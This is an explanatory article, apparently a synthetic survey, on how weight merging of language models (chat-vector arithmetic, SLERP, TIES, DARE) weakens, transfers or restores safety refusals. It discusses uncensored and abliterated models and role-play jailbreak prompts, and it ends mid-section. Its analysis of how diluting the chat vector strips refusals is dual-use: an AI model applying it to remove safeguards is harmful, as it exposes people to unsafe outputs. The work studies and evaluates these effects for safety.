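# How model merging removes, transfers and restores safety refusals, and what this shows about where refusal is stored

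## Refusals, fine-tuning and the arithmetic of merging

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers used to turn the input text into a prediction. Model merging uses arithmetic to combine the weights of two or more models that share an architecture and an ancestor, without further training. The result is a single model the same size as each parent. It often has some of each parent's skills, but it may not have their refusals. A refusal here means that a model declines to carry out a request it treats as harmful.

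Anyone who downloads a model's weights can merge them with those of other models, using little compute and no training data. The developer cannot see or undo the merge, so the model's refusals last only as long as the weights that produce them stay intact.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. These tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Counts vary with the method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, while *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original repositories and another 8,164 that redistribute them. The tags do not show how many of these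 models are merges, and tagged models may still refuse some requests. In an earlier survey of 8,608 uncensored models, cited in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### From predicting text to refusing

Each layer of a model takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone edits or retrains the model. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights.

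Developers set the weights in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model reads a very large body of text and an optimiser nudges every weight to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or word-piece):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights and $x_i$ is the i-th token. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Given a dangerous question, it may continue with an answer, more questions, or a forum argument about the question, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in its training text.

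Instruction tuning comes next, and *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual path. Developers first fine-tune the model on pairs of prompts and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For RLHF, they collect people's judgements of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the chat model so that its answers score well. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and trains on the preferences directly. Refusals can enter at either stage, because some of the example responses decline harmful requests and raters prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer.

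The result is an instruction-tuned model that answers most requests and refuses some. The model file doesn't label which weights produce the refusals. The training that taught the model to refuse also taught it to follow the chat format, keep to a tone and stop when it has finished, and all of this was learned in one set of weights. Later fine-tuning changes the same set. A specialist model, one fine-tuned for a subject such as medicine or mathematics, may start from the pretrained model or from the instruction-tuned one, and most of the arithmetic below depends on which one it started from.

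### Task vectors

The standard way to talk about what a stretch of training did to a model comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They define a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, weight by weight:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$$

A task vector τ is a list of how far each of a model's weights moved during fine-tuning. One can multiply it by a number λ, the merging weight, and add it to the weights θ of any model with the same architecture, giving θ + λτ. Adding τ with λ = 1 to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model. It is more interesting to add several task vectors together, subtract one, or add one to a model that never had that training. Ilharco and colleagues call these operations task arithmetic.

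Experiments show that adding and subtracting task vectors can work, even though a neural network is far from linear in its weights. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs among a thousand samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction came from the direction of the change rather than its size. They also added two task vectors from different image-classification tasks to one image model, which reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. With all eight vectors, it reached 91.2%.

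Their tentative explanation is that task vectors from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, meaning each moves the model in a direction mostly unrelated to the others, so they interfere little. They measured this on image classifiers, where vectors from similar tasks overlapped more. Their data can't show whether a vector that contains refusal training is nearly orthogonal to one from, say, medical training.

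The task vector that matters most for refusals is the instruction-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, which we call c. Huang and colleagues named it the chat vector and added it to models that had been further pretrained in Chinese or Korean, so that the models would follow instructions and decline harmful ones. It contains everything that instruction tuning changed, including whichever changes produce refusals.

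All of this assumes a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give two reasons. One is that the hidden units of a network can come in any order without changing what it computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts will have unrelated orders, and averaging them mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model preserves the order. The other reason is distance. If L bounds the curvature of the loss, the loss of the average of two models exceeds the average of their losses by at most

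$$\frac{L}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

and models fine-tuned from the same start tend to lie close together. This is a reassuring bound for general competence. It is less reassuring for refusals, since the loss is an average over a great deal of text, and a model could lose much of its refusing while that average hardly moved.

### Four ways to merge

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models:

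$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) notes that averaging two models' weights is equivalent to averaging their task vectors when the models share an ancestor, because each model contributes half of the ancestor's weights and the halves add up to one full copy.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) credits it to Shoemake (1985) and gives the formula, which with λ as the share of the second model is

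$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\theta_2$$

where Ω is the angle between them. The purpose is to keep the merged weights from shrinking, as an average of two vectors that point different ways does. For two fine-tuned relatives, though, the angle is usually tiny, and as Ω approaches zero the two fractions approach 1 − λ and λ. SLERP then is linear averaging for practical purposes. The code behind *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) switches to the linear formula outright when two blocks of weights are nearly parallel. A table by Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, fits this: they merged Llama-2-7B-Chat with the medical model Meditron-7B, and the linear and SLERP versions scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks. (None of the six tests refusal.)

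Some researchers apply SLERP to the task vectors and then add the result to the pretrained model, as in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*. Task vectors can be nearly perpendicular, and SLERP then gives a noticeably different result from linear averaging. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, SLERP gives each a coefficient of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. A merge described as using SLERP can therefore contain quite different amounts of the chat vector, depending on whether SLERP was applied to the full weights or to the task vectors.

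TIES starts from the observation that task vectors are full of small changes that do little, and that two vectors often push the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with this in three steps. They trim each task vector, keeping only its largest entries and setting the rest to zero. They then elect a sign for each weight p, and finally average only the entries that agree with it:

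$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_t \hat\tau_t^{\,p}\Big), \qquad \tau_m^{\,p} = \text{mean of the nonzero } \hat\tau_t^{\,p} \text{ whose sign is } \gamma^p$$

The merged model is the pretrained one plus λτ_m. Song and Zheng describe the sign election as a majority vote, but the formula sums magnitudes, so one large change can outweigh several small ones. In tests on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of a task vector's entries worked about as well as keeping them all.

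DARE is a treatment that one gives to task vectors before merging them by some other method. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set a random fraction p of the entries to zero and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p):

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Each entry of m is 1 with probability p and marks a change to drop, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The rescaling leaves the expected value of every entry, and so of each layer's output, unchanged. DARE could drop 90% of the changes, and in large models 99%, with little loss on mathematics, code or instruction following, but dropping even 10% of the weights themselves ruined the model. DARE also fails when the changes are large. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pretraining on a large new body of text can move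 weights by around 0.03, which is too much for DARE. That may be why the DARE version was the worst of the merges with Meditron, which had undergone extensive medical pretraining.

### What each merge does to the chat vector

Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights. The instruction-tuned model is θ₀ + c. Suppose someone has trained a specialist from the same pretrained model, with task vector e, so that its weights are θ₀ + e. Now interpolate from the instruction-tuned model towards the specialist:

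$$(1-\lambda)(\theta_0 + c) + \lambda(\theta_0 + e) = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda e$$

This kind of merge keeps the pretrained weights intact but scales down the chat vector, leaving half of it at λ = 0.5. All the weight changes from instruction tuning shrink by the same factor, including those behind refusals. This happens whatever the specialist learned, even if its training data contained nothing harmful. The merge with Meditron is an example, since both parents were derived separately from Llama-2-7B.

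If one instead adds the specialist's task vector to the instruction-tuned model, the result is

$$\theta_0 + c + \lambda e$$

and c stays whole for any λ. Refusals may still suffer, because λe changes the activations on which the refusing weights act, but there is no dilution.

Often the specialist's makers started from the instruction-tuned model, so its weights are θ₀ + c + d, where d is whatever the extra fine-tuning changed. Interpolating between the instruction-tuned model and this descendant of it gives

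$$(1-\lambda)(\theta_0 + c) + \lambda(\theta_0 + c + d) = \theta_0 + c + \lambda d$$

The merge again leaves c unchanged and scales only d, which contains both the new skill and any damage that the fine-tuning did to refusals. A smaller λ reduces both. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) studies this kind of merge, between an aligned model and its own fine-tuned version.

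One formula covers both interpolations. Let s be the share of the chat vector that the specialist still carries: 0 if it comes straight from the pretrained model, 1 if it comes from the instruction-tuned model and fine-tuning left c alone, and something in between if fine-tuning wore c down. The merged model then carries a share of

$$1 - \lambda(1 - s)$$

This also applies to a specialist model whose makers gave it some refusal training of their own, to the extent that their training moved the weights in the same direction as c.

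In a toy example with invented numbers, a model has only three weights, with c = (0.4, −0.2, 0) and e = (0, 0.3, 0.6). A second specialist, trained from the instruction-tuned model, has d = (−0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Its fine-tuning removed a quarter of the 0.4 that instruction tuning had added to weight 1.

| Model (all numbers invented) | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Share of c left in weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
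| Pretrained | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.40 | 1.80 | −1.00 | all |
| Specialist trained from the pretrained model | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.40 | none |
| Halfway between that specialist and the instruction-tuned model | 1.20 | 2.05 | −0.70 | 1/2 |
| Instruction-tuned model plus half of e | 1.40 | 1.95 | −0.70 | all |
| Specialist trained from the instruction-tuned model | 1.30 | 2.10 | −0.40 | 3/4 |
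| Halfway between that specialist and the instruction-tuned model | 1.35 | 1.95 | −0.70 | 7/8 |
| TIES merge of c and e (no trimming, λ = 1) | 1.40 | 2.30 | −0.40 | all |

Suppose this model refuses harmful requests whenever weight 1 is above 1.25. Halfway to the specialist trained from the pretrained model, weight 1 is 1.20 and the model no longer refuses, though half the chat vector remains. At λ = 0.3, weight 1 would be 1.28 and the model would refuse just as it did before merging. The identity is exact for the weights, but behaviour need not change in proportion to them. Real models have no single weight that switches refusal on or off at a threshold, and only experiments can show how gradually their refusals fade as c shrinks.

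TIES keeps c's entry whole at weight 1, where e has none, but removes it at weight 2, where the two entries have opposite signs and e's is larger. If the refusals had depended on weight 2, TIES would have removed them, whereas plain averaging would have kept half of c's entry there. DARE leaves c unchanged on average, so whether c is diluted depends on the merge that follows.

A merging weight of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which model the specialist was derived from and whether the researchers averaged the models or added their weight changes. Yu and colleagues write task arithmetic as θ₀ + λ(c + e), which equals the plain average at λ = 0.5 and full addition at λ = 1.

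### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers usually measure whether a merge weakened refusals by sending the model a fixed list of harmful prompts and scoring its answers. There are several scoring methods, and they can give different results for the same model.

Keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It is fast and reproducible, but it misses refusals in unusual words or another language, and it counts answers that apologize and then comply as refusals. Merging makes this worse because the chat vector contains the model's manner of speaking as well as its refusals. A merged model may therefore refuse as often as its parent but in different words, which keyword matching would record as a loss of safety.

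A judge model is a second language model that marks each answer as safe or unsafe based on its meaning, without relying on particular wording. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge answers to Chinese prompts covering seven kinds of harm, including insults, crime and physical injury. A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions and on what it fails to recognize, and two judges with different instructions can produce different rates of unsafe answers for the same set.

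A judge of this kind yields a safe-output rate, the share of answers to harmful prompts that it marks safe. This is often close to the refusal rate, but it can be higher when a model fails to answer for some other reason. Suppose that out of 100 harmful prompts a merged model refuses 60, produces confused or irrelevant text for 25, and complies with 15 (invented numbers again). Its refusal rate is 60%, but its safe-output rate may be as high as 85%. Merging can garble a model's output, so a merged model that appears safer may not be refusing more often.

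Besides subtracting a task vector, Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove toxicity by training GPT-2 to do badly on toxic text. Toxic outputs fell to 0.0%, the best figure in the comparison, but the model could no longer write. Its perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as its predictions get worse, went from 16.4 to more than ten billion. The starting point also matters, because the original GPT-2, which has no refusal training, was already non-toxic in 95.2% of its samples. A high safe rate on mild prompts may therefore have nothing to do with refusal.

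A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any list of harmful requests. Careful studies therefore also count how often a model refuses harmless questions, particularly ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. This measure is imperfect too, because people disagree about which borderline questions deserve an answer, and nearly any model looks well calibrated on a list of obviously harmless ones. Still, a rise in refusals of harmful prompts is much more meaningful when refusals of harmless ones have not risen and scores on ordinary tests have not dropped.

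## Adding the chat vector, and taking part of it away

If instruction tuning puts refusals into the weights it changes, adding those changes to a model with no safety training should make it refuse, and removing part of them from a chat model should make it refuse less. Huang and colleagues added Llama 2's chat vector to models trained on Chinese. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried something close to the removal by moving newer chat models back toward their pretrained versions a tenth at a time, although refusal was not their main interest.

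### Refusals carried into Chinese

Huang and colleagues pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, such as news, Wikipedia and government reports, then added the chat vector. They also fine-tuned the Chinese model without the vector on about 80,000 prompts and answers that GPT-4 had written, and tested the fine-tuned model with and without the vector. For comparison, they gave Llama 2 Chat the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.

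They drew 200 prompts at random from each of the seven harm categories in Safety Prompts, a Chinese test collection, and told the judge, GPT-3.5, that an answer to an unsafe prompt should reject or disapprove of it. They ran the same test on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another group had pretrained on Chinese, and on its fine-tuned version, Chinese-Alpaca 13B. For the last column below, which measures ordinary instruction following, GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 80 everyday questions out of 10.

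| Model | Unsafe, insults (%) | Unsafe, crimes (%) | Unsafe, mean of seven categories (%) | Safety answers in Chinese (%) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese Llama 2** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 | 99.9 | 6.13 |
| Pretrained, plus vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 62.6 | 7.03 |
| Fine-tuned, plus vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 100 | 7.37 |
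| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 99.9 | 6.46 |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 100 | 7.58 |
| Pretrained, plus half the vector | 47.5 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 99.9 | 4.61 |
| Pretrained, plus vector | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.07 |
| Fine-tuned, plus half the vector | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 7.89 |
| Fine-tuned, plus vector | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 48.1 | 7.86 |

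The cleanest comparison is between the fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model with and without the vector, since nothing else differs. Adding the vector cut unsafe answers from 66.0% to 7.5% on insults and from 37.5% to 2.5% on crimes. It also reduced unsafe answers on discrimination and privacy. The model had almost no room to improve on physical harm and mental health, where it gave unsafe answers to only 1.5% and 1.0% of prompts without the vector.

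At least some of the safe answers were clearly refusals. One prompt asked how to get each new password in a bank's system. The fine-tuned model without the vector suggested ways to attack the bank, while both models with the vector declined or said they had no access, and referred the user to the bank. Asked for lessons in swearing, the pretrained model with the vector answered only "No" in Chinese.

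The order of training also mattered. Llama 2 Chat, which had its safety training before its Chinese training, gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of the crime prompts. The model that received the chat vector after its Chinese training gave unsafe answers to 2.5%. Both models drew on Llama 2's safety training and the same Chinese data. The most likely explanation is that the later Chinese training weakened some of Llama 2 Chat's refusals, and that adding the vector last avoided this.

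The transfer was weaker when harmful requests were disguised as role-play. Huang and colleagues also tested 1,000 prompts designed to get around refusals by asking the model to play a role. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 46.6% of these without the vector and 32.1% with it, so the vector eliminated less than a third of the unsafe answers. The pretrained model with the vector gave unsafe answers to 23.0%. Perhaps fine-tuning had made the other model more likely to take on the role, but the experiment can't show this.

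Huang and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless questions, though a model that refused everything could hardly have scored 7.37 out of 10 on everyday ones. They also reported no Safety Prompts result for a Chinese pretrained model without any of the vector, which makes the half-strength results hard to interpret. The closest result comes from a different test, in which the model continues a piece of text and software rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Adding the vector to the pretrained Traditional Chinese model lowered the average from 0.16 to 0.07 in Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.08 in English. This shows that the vector changed the model's behavior, but not that it caused refusals, because a model can continue a text politely without refusing anything.

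### Half the vector

The pretrained Chinese-LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of the insult prompts with half the chat vector added, and to 2.5% with the full vector. One could interpret this as a threshold like the one in the earlier toy example.

Two strengths are not enough to tell whether refusals faded in proportion to the vector or dropped at a threshold. The rate was 2.5% at full strength and 47.5% at half strength. A straight line through those points reaches 92.5% at zero, which is a believable rate for a model with no safety training. If the true rate at zero is near that, refusals faded in proportion to the vector. If it is closer to 50%, the first half of the vector had almost no effect, and most of the change came between half and full strength.

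The model with half the vector was also bad at following instructions. It scored 4.61 on the everyday questions, far below every other model in the table, and its drop in refusals could be part of this general failure. A model that only partly behaves as an assistant may well continue an insult instead of replying to the person who wrote it. GPT-3.5 had instructions to look for rejection or disapproval, so it would probably have marked such an answer as unsafe.

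By category, the half-strength model gave the most unsafe answers on insults (47.5%), discrimination (28.5%) and crimes (17.0%). These were also the three worst categories for the Traditional Chinese model with fine-tuning and no vector, which followed instructions fairly well but lacked refusals. A model that mostly produced nonsense would be less likely to fail in the same categories. But the half-strength model also gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the mental-health prompts and 9.0% of the ethics prompts, compared with 1.0% and 4.0% for the fine-tuned model. It was therefore probably short of both refusals and competence, and the published figures don't separate the two problems.

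The fine-tuned Chinese-Alpaca provides little evidence about how much of the vector a model needs in order to refuse, because it had already learned to answer safely from its own fine-tuning. Its unsafe rate on insults was 5.0% with no vector and 1.5% with half the vector, a difference of seven answers out of 200. The results at half and full strength differed by a single answer. They do show that adding half the vector does no harm to a model that already behaves well.

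The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model followed instructions but gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the insult prompts, so it was the right model for testing how refusals return as more of the chat vector is added. Adding the vector at five or six strengths would have shown this with competence roughly constant, but Huang and colleagues added it only at full strength.

### Answers in English, and current use

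Huang and colleagues tried half the vector because models with the full vector often answered Chinese prompts in English. On the safety prompts, the pretrained Chinese-LLaMA wrote only 20.9% of its answers in Chinese with the full vector, compared with 99.9% with half the vector.

The best safety figure in the table, a 2.5% unsafe rate on insults, is harder to interpret because the model answered mostly in English, much as Llama 2 Chat would. Harmful prompts also seem to draw more English answers than harmless ones. The same model answered 65.0% of the everyday questions in Chinese, and the other two models that sometimes switched language show the same pattern. Llama 2 may have learned its refusals mainly in English, so that whatever makes the model refuse also makes it more likely to answer in English. The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model is better evidence that refusals can move between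 languages, because with the full vector it answered every safety prompt in Chinese and its unsafe rate on insults still fell to 7.5%.

Developers still use the method. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two eight-billion-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, to Estonian. They pretrained each model further on a mixture that included 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, fine-tuned it, and then added the chat vector from the original developer's instruction-tuned version. Half strength worked best for Llama. Adding the vector raised the share of instructions that the Llama model followed from 51.7% to 61.4% in Estonian and from 75.3% to 81.7% in English. Estonian speakers who compared answers in pairs also preferred the version with the vector on every criterion, including grammar.

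The grammar result is odd because the original Llama 3.1 chat model was not good at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector carries language-independent habits of instruction following and reasoning. If so, it might also transfer refusals, but nobody has tested the merged models' safety in Estonian, including Dorkin and colleagues, who warn against assuming that these models inherit the safety of the original chat models. The results from the Chinese models don't settle the question either. With half the vector, one model had an unsafe rate of 1.5% on insults and another had 47.5%, depending on what each had learned before the merge.

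### Merging back toward the pretrained model

Hu and colleagues scaled down the chat vector for a different reason, which was to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning tends to cause. For Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard knowledge test rose from 0.02 before instruction tuning to 0.53 after it. A merge halfway back to the pretrained model cut the gap to 0.27. The merge was also more accurate (44.1%) than the pretrained model (42.4%) and the instruction-tuned one (39.8%). They recommend the halfway point as a simple default, so people have a good reason to make merges that drop half the chat vector.

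To see how this affects safety, they tested nine merges each of Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Each merge adds λ times the chat vector to the pretrained weights, so λ is the share of the instruction-tuned model. They used two safety tests. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which a lower score counts as safer. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some of them hateful, on which a higher score counts as safer. The table below also includes IFEval, which measures instruction following rather than safety. Its score is the percentage of prompts on which the model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

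| λ | Gemma IFEval | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 29.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 71.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

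The WMDP scores hardly change, as one would expect. WMDP tests what the model knows, regardless of what it would tell a user, and there is no obvious way for merging two versions of the same model to add or erase much knowledge of chemistry.

Removing a tenth of the chat vector (λ = 0.9) lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. Qwen's score fell by 25 points, to slightly below that of its pretrained version. Yet Gemma's instruction-following score barely changed, from 77.1% to 76.2%. This differs from the half-strength Chinese-LLaMA, where unsafe answers and poor instruction following appeared together, so either could have caused the other.

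Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of toxicity in generated text, but in the standard ToxiGen task of the evaluation software they used, the model labels statements as hateful or not. That would explain why Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, since a model that gives every statement the same label gets the same score every time. If so, the merges lost some of their ability to recognize hate speech, or to answer in the required format. A chat model may well need to recognize hate speech in order to refuse, but the test doesn't measure refusal, so these scores don't show that refusals collapsed.

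The size of the jump also calls for some caution. Llama-3.1-8B, which Hu and colleagues included in their other tests, fell from 73.0% to 39.2% on IFEval over the same last tenth, and Qwen fell from 71.4% to 56.8%. Some behaviors may depend on the last bit of the chat vector, or the researchers may have prompted the released and merged models differently. A finer sweep between 0.9 and 1, on prompts that call for refusals, would be worth running.

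Adding more than the whole chat vector does not help. With 1.1 times the vector, Gemma still followed 75.4% of the IFEval instructions, but with twice the vector it followed only 10.3% and failed almost completely at mathematics. Hu and colleagues did not test these models for safety, though a judge might well have marked such useless answers as safe.

### Is a merge as safe as the pretrained model?

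Hu and colleagues conclude that merges of this kind add no new risk. They reason that the pretrained (base) model is already public, and that any merge between it and the chat model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

Hu and colleagues' own scores don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges did worse on ToxiGen than the pretrained Qwen, scoring 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. All nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored higher on WMDP than their pretrained models. The differences are small, three points at most, and some may be noise, but "inherently" means that they can't occur at all. Weight averaging doesn't guarantee that a merged model will behave somewhere between its parents, and Hu and colleagues' main finding is that merges can be more accurate than both.

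The bigger problem is that harm depends on how useful a model's answers are as well as on which requests it refuses. The halfway Gemma merge has the same ToxiGen score as the pretrained Gemma, but it follows more than twice as many instructions (47.5% against 19.4%) and solves far more of the hardest problems in a mathematics test (43.0% against 16.3%). If its refusals are no stronger than the pretrained model's, it is more dangerous, because it will more often give a usable answer to a harmful request. At λ = 0.9, the merge follows instructions about as well as the chat model.

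The argument seems right about people determined to misuse Gemma. They can already download the pretrained weights and train them to follow instructions without any refusals, so a merge gives them little that is new. But the argument doesn't cover ordinary users, who download a merge because it scores well and assume that it refuses like the chat model it resembles. These users need a comparison with the instruction-tuned model, and on ToxiGen each of the eighteen merges scored more than twenty points below its instruction-tuned parent. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues do tell practitioners to test any merge thoroughly for safety before using it.

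One could test this directly by sending harmful requests to the merges at each λ and counting the answers that are both compliant and competent. Until someone does, the floor argument is unproven for merges that follow instructions better than the pretrained model, which is nearly all of them.

### Pretrained models that refuse

Many pretrained models refuse a good share of harmful requests without any chat training, though the argument also assumes that they are about as unsafe as a model can be. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% of the harmful prompts in BeaverTails, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, the same models complied with between 33% and 48% of the requests, and the rest of their answers were refusals or other failures.

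In 2024, three earlier base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, also gave stock refusals to an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, while the chat models made from them refused 90%. But *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the pretrained OLMo-2 1B, although every later version of that model refused nearly all the test prompts.

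A model that only predicts text can refuse because of how researchers prompt it. They usually lay out the request as a short script, with a line for the user and an empty line for the assistant. The model fills in what an assistant would probably write, which can be a refusal, so the refusal rate depends heavily on the script. Pythia 12B, a pretrained model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the script had only the two speakers. When a two-sentence introduction described a chat with a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though in many cases it only said that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

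The first words of the answer matter just as much. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained Olmo-3-7B the opening of each answer and let it write the rest, using 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound similar. When the answer began with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including a harmless question about stopping a Python program. Another opening, which the researchers had chosen because it improved the model's mathematics, made it refuse more selectively, much as its instruction-tuned versions do. With that opening, 0.2% of the answers to unsafe prompts contained harmful content, compared with 42.4% for a nearly identical opening.

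A pretrained model's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt, so a study that merges toward a pretrained model should report the prompt it used. The refusal rate at λ = 0 could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100 percent, and the whole curve between the two parent models would change with it.

The usual objection to these findings is that the models aren't "pretrained only". Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the web has filled up with chatbot transcripts, including refusals. Developers also add such material deliberately. According to its Qwen2 report, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data and mixed in instruction data. The Estonian project's further pretraining included 7.4 billion tokens of text containing synthetic instructions. According to this objection, training on thousands of chatbot refusals would be enough to explain a model's own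 refusals.

LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that chatbot text in the training data doesn't fully explain why pretrained models refuse. Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out, and the model still refuses about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals are short and blunt, and often amount to saying that it doesn't know how to help, whereas the chat model made from it gives a long moral explanation. People wrote "sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots did, usually because they were unable to help. Chatbot text probably explains why newer pretrained models refuse so fluently, and may partly explain how often they refuse, but a pretrained model can refuse some instructions without having seen it.

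The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its model Olmo-3, so Wang and colleagues could compare the model's activations during an answer with its activations on documents from that data. When an answer opened with an apology, the activations moved toward those for texts containing refusals. This fits the idea that the model learned to refuse from refusals in its training data, but it is only a correlation. For mathematics, they also retrained the model on edited data, and this changed which openings triggered careful reasoning. They didn't repeat that experiment for refusals.

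The chat vector therefore can't contain everything that makes a chat model refuse. Merging a chat model toward its pretrained model scales down what instruction tuning added but leaves what pretraining had already put there. How much the two have in common may vary between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the chat version of Gemma-2-9B still refused 87% of harmful prompts after the pretrained model's refusal direction was removed from its activations, but refused none after its own refusal direction was removed.

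Some developers now want to teach more of the safe behavior during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The model trains on these dialogues along with the rest of its pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a related method that adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the best version produced harmful completions for 1.01% of a set of prompts designed to draw them out, against 9.89% for an otherwise similar model trained without the reflections. Neither group tested a merge, but the chat vector in a model built this way would hold a smaller share of the safe behavior, so merging back to the pretrained weights should remove less of it.

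## Merging specialist models into instruction-tuned models

People more often merge a chat model with an existing specialist model, to make it good at medicine or mathematics as well, than with its own pretrained version. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how this affects refusals. Every merged model in the paper was less safe than the instruction-tuned model used to make it, by anywhere from a couple of points to more than forty.

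### Two pairs of models

The first pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the French company Mistral AI, and MAmmoTH2-7B, a specialist in science and mathematics. The second was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model. Hammoud and colleagues sent each model the 1,733 unsafe prompts in a BeaverTails test set. They used Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier, to label each answer safe or unsafe. They counted every safe answer as a refusal, so their measure is really the rate of safe answers. They also tested each model on exam questions in the subject of its pair's specialist.

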